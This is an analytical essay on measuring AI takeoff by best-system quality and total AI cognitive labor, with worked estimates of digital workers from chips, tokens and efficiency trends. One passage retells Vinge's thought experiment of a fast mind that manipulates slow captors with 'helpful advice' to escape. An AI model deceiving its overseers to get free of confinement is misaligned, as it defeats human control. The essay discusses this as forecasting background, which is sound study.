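# Best-system quality and total AI cognitive labor: two quantities for measuring AI takeoff

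## Two quantities that can grow in an AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person or organization. Its length determines how much time governments, companies and researchers have to react, and estimates range from months to decades. Two quantities are commonly used to track how fast a takeoff is going. *Best-system quality* is how hard a problem the most capable single AI system can solve, given reasonable time and running cost. *Total cognitive labor* is the thinking that all running AI systems do together. Analysts usually write it as copies × speed × quality and state it as the number of human workers needed to do the same work.

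The two quantities can grow separately because of how companies make and run AI. A *model* is a very large set of numbers, along with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A company trains a model by running the program on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce the errors. The computation used for this is *training compute*, and the company uses most of it before the model does any useful work. Afterwards, the company can load the same numbers onto as many sets of chips as it can get. Each running instance is a *copy*, and different copies can work on different jobs at once. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It normally writes them one after another, so tokens per second is a fair first measure of how fast one copy thinks. The computation used to run copies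 is *inference compute*.

More inference compute makes it possible to run more copies of an AI model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, argues that extra copies would not make an individual model more intelligent, but could be enough to run large organizations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable.

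A hypothetical example shows how much the two quantities can diverge. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of its best model, which can solve 50 of 100 research problems that experts have ranked by difficulty. Over the next year, the company's engineers either find much cheaper ways to run the model or train a much better one. The speed of each copy stays the same in both cases.

| | Copies running | Problems the best system can solve |
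|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 50 of 100 |
| After a year of cheaper running | 2,000,000 | 52 of 100 |
| After a year of better training | 100,000 | 85 of 100 |

Which year had the faster takeoff probably depends on which quantity we measure. Best-system quality rose a great deal in the year of better training and hardly at all in the year of cheaper running. Total cognitive labor probably rose more in the year of cheaper running, because the twentyfold rise in copies is far larger than any other change in the table. That comparison depends on how much the 35 newly solvable problems are worth, which the table doesn't specify. If each new copy counts as 1.7 old ones, because it solves 85 problems where the old one solved 50, then total labor rose by 70 percent with better training and about twentyfold with cheaper running. If the hard problems are worth fifty times as much as the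 easy ones, better training may have produced the larger increase in both quantities.

A year in which AI gets cheaper to run is plausible. Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for a future in which the work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, and they argue that this would happen even if the best systems stopped making breakthroughs.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

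Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes different ways an intellect could exceed the human one, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest case is a whole brain emulation, meaning a working simulation of a human brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The speed is also a handicap, because anything that depends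 on the outside world becomes a very long wait. To such a mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall. The definition doesn't imply that the fast mind can do anything the original could not have done with enough years.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom holds that this form does best on tasks that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. Adding members or organizing them better can improve it.

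Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It is distinctive because it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, however many of them try. He compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

The collective form fits a little awkwardly with the others because its definition sets the bar at whatever the best existing systems can do. Those systems include companies and whole scientific fields, so the bar rises as organizations improve, as a participant in the reading group complained. Bostrom's earlier definition, in the 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excludes companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and do worse than one brain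 in many fields. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a very high bar. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. One brilliant system or a collective of millions of instances could qualify.

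Bostrom then asks whether it matters which form of superintelligence arrives first. He distinguishes direct reach, which is what a form can do by itself, from indirect reach, which also includes what it can do through the things it builds. The three forms differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but Bostrom takes their indirect reach to be the same because each could in time create the others. A very fast mind has centuries of subjective time to design a better mind, and a large, well-run collective can set up a research program to do the same.

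If this is right, a civilization that gets vast numbers of copies before it gets great quality can still eventually achieve anything it could have achieved by getting quality first. But equal indirect reach implies very little about how that transition would happen, which is what takeoff is about. Two million copies of the 52-problem model might produce the 85-problem model within a month, or they might need twenty years. It also leaves open what resources the conversion would require and who would control the systems in the meantime. And the claim concerns only superintelligences, which already far exceed what people can do, so it does not imply that a large enough population of *any* kind of mind could build a better one. Whether many weaker systems can substitute for a stronger one is a separate, mostly empirical question.

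### Earlier versions of the distinction

The idea that machines could greatly exceed human intelligence was first about quality. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good compared one machine with one person, and the argument doesn't depend on the number of machines. The parallelism Good considered was within a single machine. In a remark collected on organism.earth, Good expects computer components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thinks an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

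Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished speed from quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast. Such a mind could still be dangerous. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, they could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight."

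The dog example makes it plausible that some minds are too limited for extra time to help them, but it does not show that human-level minds are among them. People, unlike dogs, already do science and build machines that extend what they can think about. Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. For AI, the question is then whether existing systems, given enough copies and enough time, could do the rewiring.

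The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a smarter one, from a speed explosion, in which faster processors are used to design still faster ones more quickly. Logically, either could happen without the other. Chalmers also shows what happens if they coincide. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and the total approaches four years however many generations there are. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point. A footnote adds a "population explosion", a rapid growth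 in the number of artificial AI researchers, which Chalmers finds in a 1985 article by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The literature had therefore discussed copies, speed and quality four years before Bostrom's book.

Perhaps the clearest treatment is *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who also contributed to *From AGI to ASI*. Hutter imagines a virtual society of software minds that gains more and more computing power. The effect depends on how the added power is used.

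If all the extra computation goes into adding minds, each individual has the same bounded computation as before, so its intelligence stays bounded too, even if the algorithms improve. The society may still produce more inventions per year, and an observer who treats it as one super-organism might see an intelligence explosion. Hutter is wary of treating it that way. Ant colonies do seem more intelligent than single ants, but it is not obvious how the effect scales, and Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

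Suppose instead that the computation speeds up the minds along with their whole virtual world. The inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they get more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though the scarcity of new information limits the improvement. Hutter expects the intelligence of individuals to rise in the remaining case, where each mind gets more computation and an algorithm that uses it well.

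### Copies and speed have units, quality does not

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence match the three factors of total cognitive labor fairly closely, though not perfectly. More copies move a system toward collective superintelligence, more speed toward speed superintelligence, and more quality toward quality superintelligence.

The product copies × speed × quality leaves out how well the copies are organized. Bostrom's collective can improve without adding members if the existing ones learn to work together better, but the product would stay the same. The product also treats ten copies as equal to one copy at ten times the speed, which is often wrong. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes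 that a fast mind can generally match a comparable collective, except possibly where the collective benefits from the variety of its members.

The factors are also hard to separate. Many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more computation to spend on a problem, as Hutter observes, so it is hard to say where speed ends and intelligence begins. Current language models, for example, solve harder problems if they first write out a long chain of reasoning, so a company can use the same inference compute to run more copies or to let fewer copies think for longer. A definition of best-system quality therefore has to mention reasonable time and cost. It is also hard to say what counts as one system. Neil Lawrence points out in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that machines communicate with one another in gigabits per second and humans in bits per second. A thousand copies that exchange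 their work at gigabit rates might reasonably count as a thousand workers or as one large mind.

These problems are manageable. The serious one is that quality, unlike copies and speed, has no natural unit. Anyone with access to a company's data centers could in principle count the copies and measure how fast they generate tokens, and everyone would agree on what a doubling of either means. *Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones. It is clear what it means to bake twice as many cakes or to bake one in half the time, but it is hard to say what a cake twice as good would be. Chalmers's machines that are "10 percent more intelligent" depend on his explicit assumption that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the lack of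 an agreed measure among the arguments against treating an intelligence explosion as inevitable.

The most developed candidate is a score that Hutter devised with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. It is an agent's expected performance averaged over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, and it runs from zero to one. Nobody can compute it exactly, so it serves as a definition rather than a practical measure. Even if it could be computed, the choice of scale would remain a problem, which Hutter illustrates with chess. If a program's intelligence *I* rises at a steady rate toward 1, the score for perfect play, there is no explosion on that scale. But 1/(1 − *I*), which ranks all programs in exactly the same order, goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 is a 10% increase on the original scale and a tenfold increase on the other. Hutter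 finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that among near-perfect competitors a tiny edge might decide who survives, in which case the second scale would better reflect what matters.

"Quality doubled this year" has no meaning until someone picks a scale, and different scales can make the same history look like a slow takeoff or a fast one. Ranking systems is safer than measuring them, but even a ranking can fail because AI abilities are uneven, and one system may be better at proofs while another is better at running a long project. Bostrom's account of takeoff has the same problem. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the next chapter, summarizes his account with a formula in which growth in intelligence equals optimization power (roughly, the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). The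 formula uses a single number for growth in intelligence and does not specify whether twenty times as many copies count as more intelligence or only as more effort toward getting it.

Total cognitive labor has the same problem, because quality is one of its factors. For work that people can do, it helps to state the total as the number of human workers who would finish the work in the same time. This measure is undefined for problems that no number of people could solve.

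## Counting AI labor: from chips to human-equivalent workers

For work that people can do, analysts usually estimate total cognitive labor from hardware. They work out how many tokens a company's chips produce in a day, then divide by the number of tokens that correspond to one person's working day:

tokens per day = inference compute × utilization ÷ computation per token

human-equivalent workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human workday

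*Utilization* is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic capacity that goes into useful work. The first line contains engineering quantities, most of which someone with access to a company's records could look up. The number of tokens in a human workday is much harder to estimate because people don't think in tokens, and plausible values differ by a factor of more than thirty.

### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

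The research institute Epoch AI published a full worked example, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimates how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on the chips it had in autumn 2025.

Denain and colleagues estimated from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common unit. About 44 percent of it, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, was for running models. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations per second, so 480,000 could in theory do about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. Real utilization is much lower, and they assumed it was 5 to 30 percent. They used a figure of about 10²⁵ operations a day, which corresponds to 12 percent utilization.

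The computation per token depends on the model's size. Many large models use only some of their *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, for any given token. Each parameter in use needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, so Denain and colleagues guessed that it uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token, which requires 100 to 600 billion operations. They estimated the resulting output at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

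They also estimated the output from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message is 16 trillion tokens. They added 25% for other companies' programs that use OpenAI's models through its API, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining both approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 980 trillion tokens a month that July, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

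Denain and colleagues then converted tokens to workers in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, which they estimate at about 380 words per minute, or about 180,000 words (240,000 tokens) in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That calculation assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. The other conversion avoids this assumption by comparing finished tasks. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, has measured how long a skilled person takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday is therefore equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

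Their combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Denain and colleagues give the 7 million figure in the text but "tens of millions" in the abstract. The METR conversion seems the more trustworthy of the two because it starts from completed tasks, but it covers a narrow kind of work. For translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take up, so the same chips would count as far more translators than programmers.

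Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at frontier AI companies. It is about two orders of magnitude smaller than the world's workforce. Whether the number seems large depends on what the workers do. A company that put even a tenth of them on AI research would have far more digital researchers than human ones.

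### Why a brain-based count is so much lower

Earlier estimates often divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a brain does about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ would be enough for only about 100,000 workers.

The methods give different estimates of how much human work a given amount of computation can do. At 240,000 tokens per workday, GPT-5 needs at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to match a person's day. A brain does about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours, at least 200 times as many. Either GPT-5 is much more efficient than a brain at the tasks it can do, or its tokens contain much less thought than a person's do. Both are probably true to some extent, and the balance will differ between tasks.

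The brain-based count is easier to defend as an estimate of how many humanlike minds the chips could run if the software were as efficient as a brain. It is a poor guide to how much work OpenAI could get done in 2025, because it doesn't depend on what GPT-5 can do. The computing power of the brain is also very uncertain.

### Updating the count to 2026

OpenAI soon had more chips than the estimate assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025 and divided its computing power that year roughly evenly between running models and research. Half of 1.74 million is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the number Denain and colleagues assumed. The table shows how their result changes if everything else in the calculation stays the same.

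| Method of conversion | Workers, autumn 2025 estimate | Workers, December 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 80 million | 145 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for METR tasks | 2.4–24 million | 4.4–44 million |
| Combined median | 7 million | 13 million |
| Computing power of a brain | about 100,000 | about 200,000 |

The new column corrects only the chips. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and its newer models may need more or fewer tokens for the same work.

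Epoch AI has also published an industry-wide count that uses a different method. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They use expected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many chips of a recent Nvidia type could be made, then multiply by the number of AI agents each chip could run. An *agent* here is one continuously running session of a model that can carry out tasks such as writing and testing software.

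The result, as listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times the 40 or so hours of a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore estimate that these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

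This is a forecast of capacity. It includes chips that nobody has made yet and assumes that every chip runs agents. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers, which would give those customers the hours of 28 to 140 million workers. The forecast also counts only hours, so an agent counts as 4.2 employees even if it works ten times as fast as a person or makes ten times as many mistakes.

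The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion people. A company can get between 11 and 58 times as many workers by accepting a less capable model, so a worker count means little unless the model is named.

### Why a new model can start work in huge numbers

A company that has just finished training a model already owns or rents enough chips to run a great many copies of it. The reason is that training takes far more computation than running. Let *N* be the number of parameters the model uses per token and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. The standard approximations are:

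training computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

running computation ≈ 2 × *N* per token

The 2 is the multiplication and addition described earlier. Training uses these two operations to compute the model's prediction, then about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust each one. Dividing the first formula by the second gives 3*D*, so the computation used to train a model could produce three times as many tokens as the model learned from.

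Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens over 100 days. Training takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and running the model takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the company switches all the training chips to running the model, they can produce 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 600 billion a day. This is the output of 2.5 million workers at the speed of human thought, or 75,000 to 750,000 if the model needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

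In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. If utilization fell to a quarter, the METR conversion would give about 19,000 to 190,000 workers. Even the low end is more than the roughly 10,000 people at frontier AI companies in 2025.

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes ten times as many chips. The number of copies rises with more training data, a shorter training period, or extra training that doesn't make the model larger. Companies now use a lot of computation to have models practice tasks after learning from text, and the simple formula leaves this out.

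Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning in a 2023 talk about AI that can do all the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024) describes a toy calculation in which the chips used to train such a system could run 40 million forward passes per second, where a *forward pass* is the computation that produces one token. Davidson compared this with the hundreds of people then working to advance the best systems.

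One forward pass might accomplish very little. Davidson allowed that the first such system might need a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's work. At that rate, forty million passes per second would be equivalent to 40,000 people thinking at once, which is still a large increase. Davidson expected later systems to match a second of an expert's thought in a few passes.

GPT-5's token use provides a rough check on the thousandfold discount. It used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, or about 28 to 280 per second of that work. The discount therefore looks too pessimistic for short software tasks. It could still be too optimistic for research that takes a person months, because a model may try many approaches that fail, and for some problems no number of tokens is enough.

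If Davidson's argument is right, total cognitive labor can jump as soon as a model is good enough to do a new kind of work. A human profession grows slowly because every new member needs years of training, whereas a company trains a model only once.

### Dividing the chips between copies and speed

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones, and the tradeoff depends largely on memory. A language model reads its prompt in parallel (*prefill*) but writes its answer one token at a time (*decode*). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the two phases separately to estimate how many tokens per second the world's chips could produce.

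During decode, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processors for every new token. This takes so long that a chip serving a single copy spends most of its time waiting for data. Companies avoid this waste by *batching*, which means fetching the parameters once and using them to write the next token for many copies. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, serving many users at once is the best way to get high output from each chip.

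Batching makes each copy slower. Each copy has its own *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results from the text so far, and the chip has to read all of these caches as well as the parameters. With enough copies, the caches fill the chip's memory.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean imagines 1,000 specialized chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and able to read 720 terabytes per second. The chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters that takes up 5 terabytes.

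To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. After the parameters and other uses, each chip has 11 terabytes of memory left for KV caches, enough for 440 copies that are each handling about 20,000 tokens of text. The chip must read 16 terabytes (5 for the parameters and 11 for the caches) to generate one token for every copy, so each copy writes 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second. To run fast copies instead, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. A group can read 7,200 terabytes per second and needs to read only about 5.3 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second.

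| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on every chip, 440 copies per chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Model on every ten chips, 10 copies per group | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making the copies 30 times as fast reduces their total output by 93 percent, so if labor is simply copies × speed, the slow arrangement does almost 15 times as much. A company would choose the fast arrangement only for work where each step depends on the step before, so that more copies wouldn't help much. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second, the slow copies run at more than five times human speed and the fast ones at about 160 times.

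Communication between chips also limits how fast a copy can run. Spreading one copy of the model over all 1,000 chips would in theory make it faster still, but the chips would have to exchange results for every token, and the delays would offset much of the gain. Dean assumes that communication within a group of ten chips is fast enough not to matter, an optimistic assumption about hardware that didn't exist at the time.

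Counting chips by their arithmetic alone can mislead, because their performance also depends heavily on memory and communication. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* proposes an index that accounts for all three. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this index, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The December 2025 figures for OpenAI above use H100 equivalents, so they may be too low.

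### AI 2027's forecast of copies and speed

Dean expected the leading AI company to choose something between the two extremes. In the forecast, the company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers. The detailed table lists 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. The forecast's summary lists higher figures for the end of 2027, about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean takes human thinking speed to be 10 words per second, so 430 tokens per second is about 32 times human speed. The summary's figures therefore amount to roughly two and a half times as much labor as the table's.

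The hardware forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which is consistent with that average.

The forecast also shows that a count of tokens may reveal little about a takeoff. By the end of 2027, Dean's 600,000 AI researchers produce about 22 trillion tokens a day. This is hardly more than Denain and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5 in 2025, yet in the scenario these researchers are superintelligent. During 2027, their token output rises less than fourfold and computing power for experiments grows about fivefold, while the assumed speedup of AI research rises from 4 times to 2,000 times. Most of the acceleration has to come from the quality of the researchers, which the scenario assumes and the calculation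 of copies and speed does not support.

### What the count leaves out

A count of human-equivalent workers applies only to tasks that AI can do. Denain and colleagues write that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because there are many tasks that current AI can't do with any amount of computation. GPT-5 was very cheap for the tasks it could do. An hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But most jobs also include tasks that AI can't do, and those remain undone however much cheap AI labor is available for the rest.

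The count also treats every token as labor, whether or not it helped anyone. A failed attempt that uses a million tokens adds about four workdays at the speed of human thought. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, reports that Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens per minute through its APIs in October 2026. That is about 46 trillion a day, or some 190 million workers at 240,000 tokens each. O'Shei argues that a significant portion comes from Google sending its own Search and Workspace queries through its models. The count therefore includes text such as the summaries above search results, which may be useful but which few people would have hired someone to write.

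Agents inflate the totals further because the company's software typically resends the model the whole history of the task at each step. In the coding benchmark from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), more than 95 percent of this input was already in the KV cache from earlier steps. A total that includes the repeated text could be twenty times as large as one that counts only new input. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Most of the agents' share was repeated text, so the fivefold difference is weak evidence of which group got more thinking done.

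Companies also differ in what they include in their token counts. Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026), an analysis of Chinese and American token figures, found that a broad and a narrow count for the same company can differ almost fourfold. On a broad count, ByteDance handled 180 trillion tokens a day and Google 107 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had much lower API volumes than ByteDance, but their combined annualized revenue was more than $100 billion, while ByteDance's AI revenue was about $4 billion. Revenue is a crude measure of usefulness, and it also reflects subscriptions and low Chinese prices, but the gap is so large that tokens from different companies probably don't represent the same amount of work.

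A fixed conversion can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose a new model does the same tasks as its predecessor with half as many tokens, and demand for those tasks stays the same. At 240,000 tokens per workday, the company appears to have half as many workers, although it gets just as much done. Correcting this requires measuring the tokens per workday again for each new model, as Denain and colleagues did for GPT-5 with METR's tasks. The correction works only for tasks that both models can finish.

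## How fast each quantity grows, and why the rates differ

The speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly the number of AI workers grows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI workers of a fixed quality that the world's chips can run grows about 25-fold a year.

The 25-fold estimate comes from multiplying two trends. First, running a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5. A little over two years later, a small model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million tokens. Second, inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on the growing stock of Nvidia chips. If each copy needs a tenth of the computation and companies have 2.5 times as much of it, they can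 run 25 times as many copies.

The world's research workforce grows by at most 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI labor grows 600 times as fast, because it grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent. Doubling times are probably a fairer comparison. AI labor doubles every eleven weeks at that rate. At 4 percent a year, the research workforce doubles every 18 years, which is about 80 times as long. The gap is still so wide that once AI did as much research thinking as people do, the combined total would soon grow at close to AI's rate.

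### More copies or smarter ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a higher figure of 75-fold, which includes improvements that companies make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools or to reason at greater length. They rely on an informal estimate from Anthropic that these improvements are equivalent to tripling the training compute every year.

Both figures assume that companies turn every improvement into extra copies, but they don't have to. *Effective training compute* is the computation used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it grows more than tenfold a year even without the later improvements. With ten times as much, a company can train either a model that matches last year's best and costs much less to run, or a better model that costs about as much to run as last year's best did.

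They expect the better model to be worth more in many cases, and point out that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers despite similar brains and education. They therefore treat 25-fold as a low estimate of how fast total cognitive labor grows.

If a company uses all its chips to run 25 times as many copies at last year's quality, it has none left to run this year's best model. It can divide its chips between the two, but it can't use the same chip for both at once. A forecast that combines the full growth in copies with the full growth in quality is therefore too high.

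### Cheaper chips enter the calculation twice

The tenfold figure is a fall in price, and prices can fall for reasons unrelated to how much computation a copy needs:

number of copies = inference compute ÷ computation per copy

price of running a copy = computation per copy × price of computation × seller's markup

Cheaper chips reduce the price of computation and therefore the price of a copy. They are also one reason inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year, since the same money buys more of it. Multiplying the growth in inference compute by the fall in the price of a copy counts cheaper chips twice. It also counts a cut in the seller's markup as new copies.

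The double counting has a fairly small effect. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. Dividing by 1.43 reduces the tenfold gain to sevenfold and the growth in copies from 25-fold to 17.5-fold.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes implies a larger correction. A company that wants the best model for its training budget increases the parameters and the training data together. Training computation therefore rises with the square of the model's size, while the computation needed to run the model rises only in proportion to its size. If better algorithms reach the same performance with a hundredth of the training computation, the new model has a tenth of the parameters, learns from a tenth of the data, and takes a tenth of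 the computation per token to run.

By this reasoning, running efficiency rises only as the square root of training efficiency. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, running efficiency grows by √10, or about 3.2-fold, and the number of copies grows 3.2 × 2.5 = 8-fold. The 75-fold figure falls to about 14-fold, because √30 is about 5.5 and 5.5 × 2.5 is about 14.

The paper's main text nevertheless assumes that doubling effective training compute roughly halves running costs. The footnote also gives some support for this. In experiments with a simple board game, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much computation at run time. Companies can also train a small model on far more data than the square-root rule assumes, which makes it cheaper to run than other models of the same quality. The square-root rule is therefore not a strict limit, but it makes a sustained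 tenfold gain from better training look optimistic.

### Measuring the gain from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues measured the fall in costs more carefully. They collected the lowest available prices for many models between April 2024 and November 2025, and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. Prices per token can mislead because a newer model may have cheaper tokens but use many more of them.

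On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the estimated cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. It fell 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics benchmark and 4.7-fold on a software benchmark, although the software data are so sparse that they are consistent with no fall. These estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Competition between providers should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. Their cost on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a 3.22-fold yearly fall, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

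The table shows what each figure implies if inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in running efficiency | Yearly growth in copies | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10x (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25x | 15,600x |
| 7x (the same, without cheaper hardware) | 17.5x | 5,400x |
| 6.75x (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | 17x | 4,800x |
| 3.22x (Gundlach and colleagues, central estimate) | 8x | 520x |
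| 1.54x (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 3.9x | 57x |

The central estimate is almost exactly the square root of ten, but this is partly luck, because the estimate depends on which models are included and on an uncertain hardware correction. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that an earlier one had already beaten, the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond was 0.85-fold, meaning that costs rose slightly. They prefer the narrower set because customers usually choose the cheapest model that performs well enough. For the hardware correction, the Epoch AI analysis they cite, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, suggests dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43, which would make the gain about 3.5-fold.

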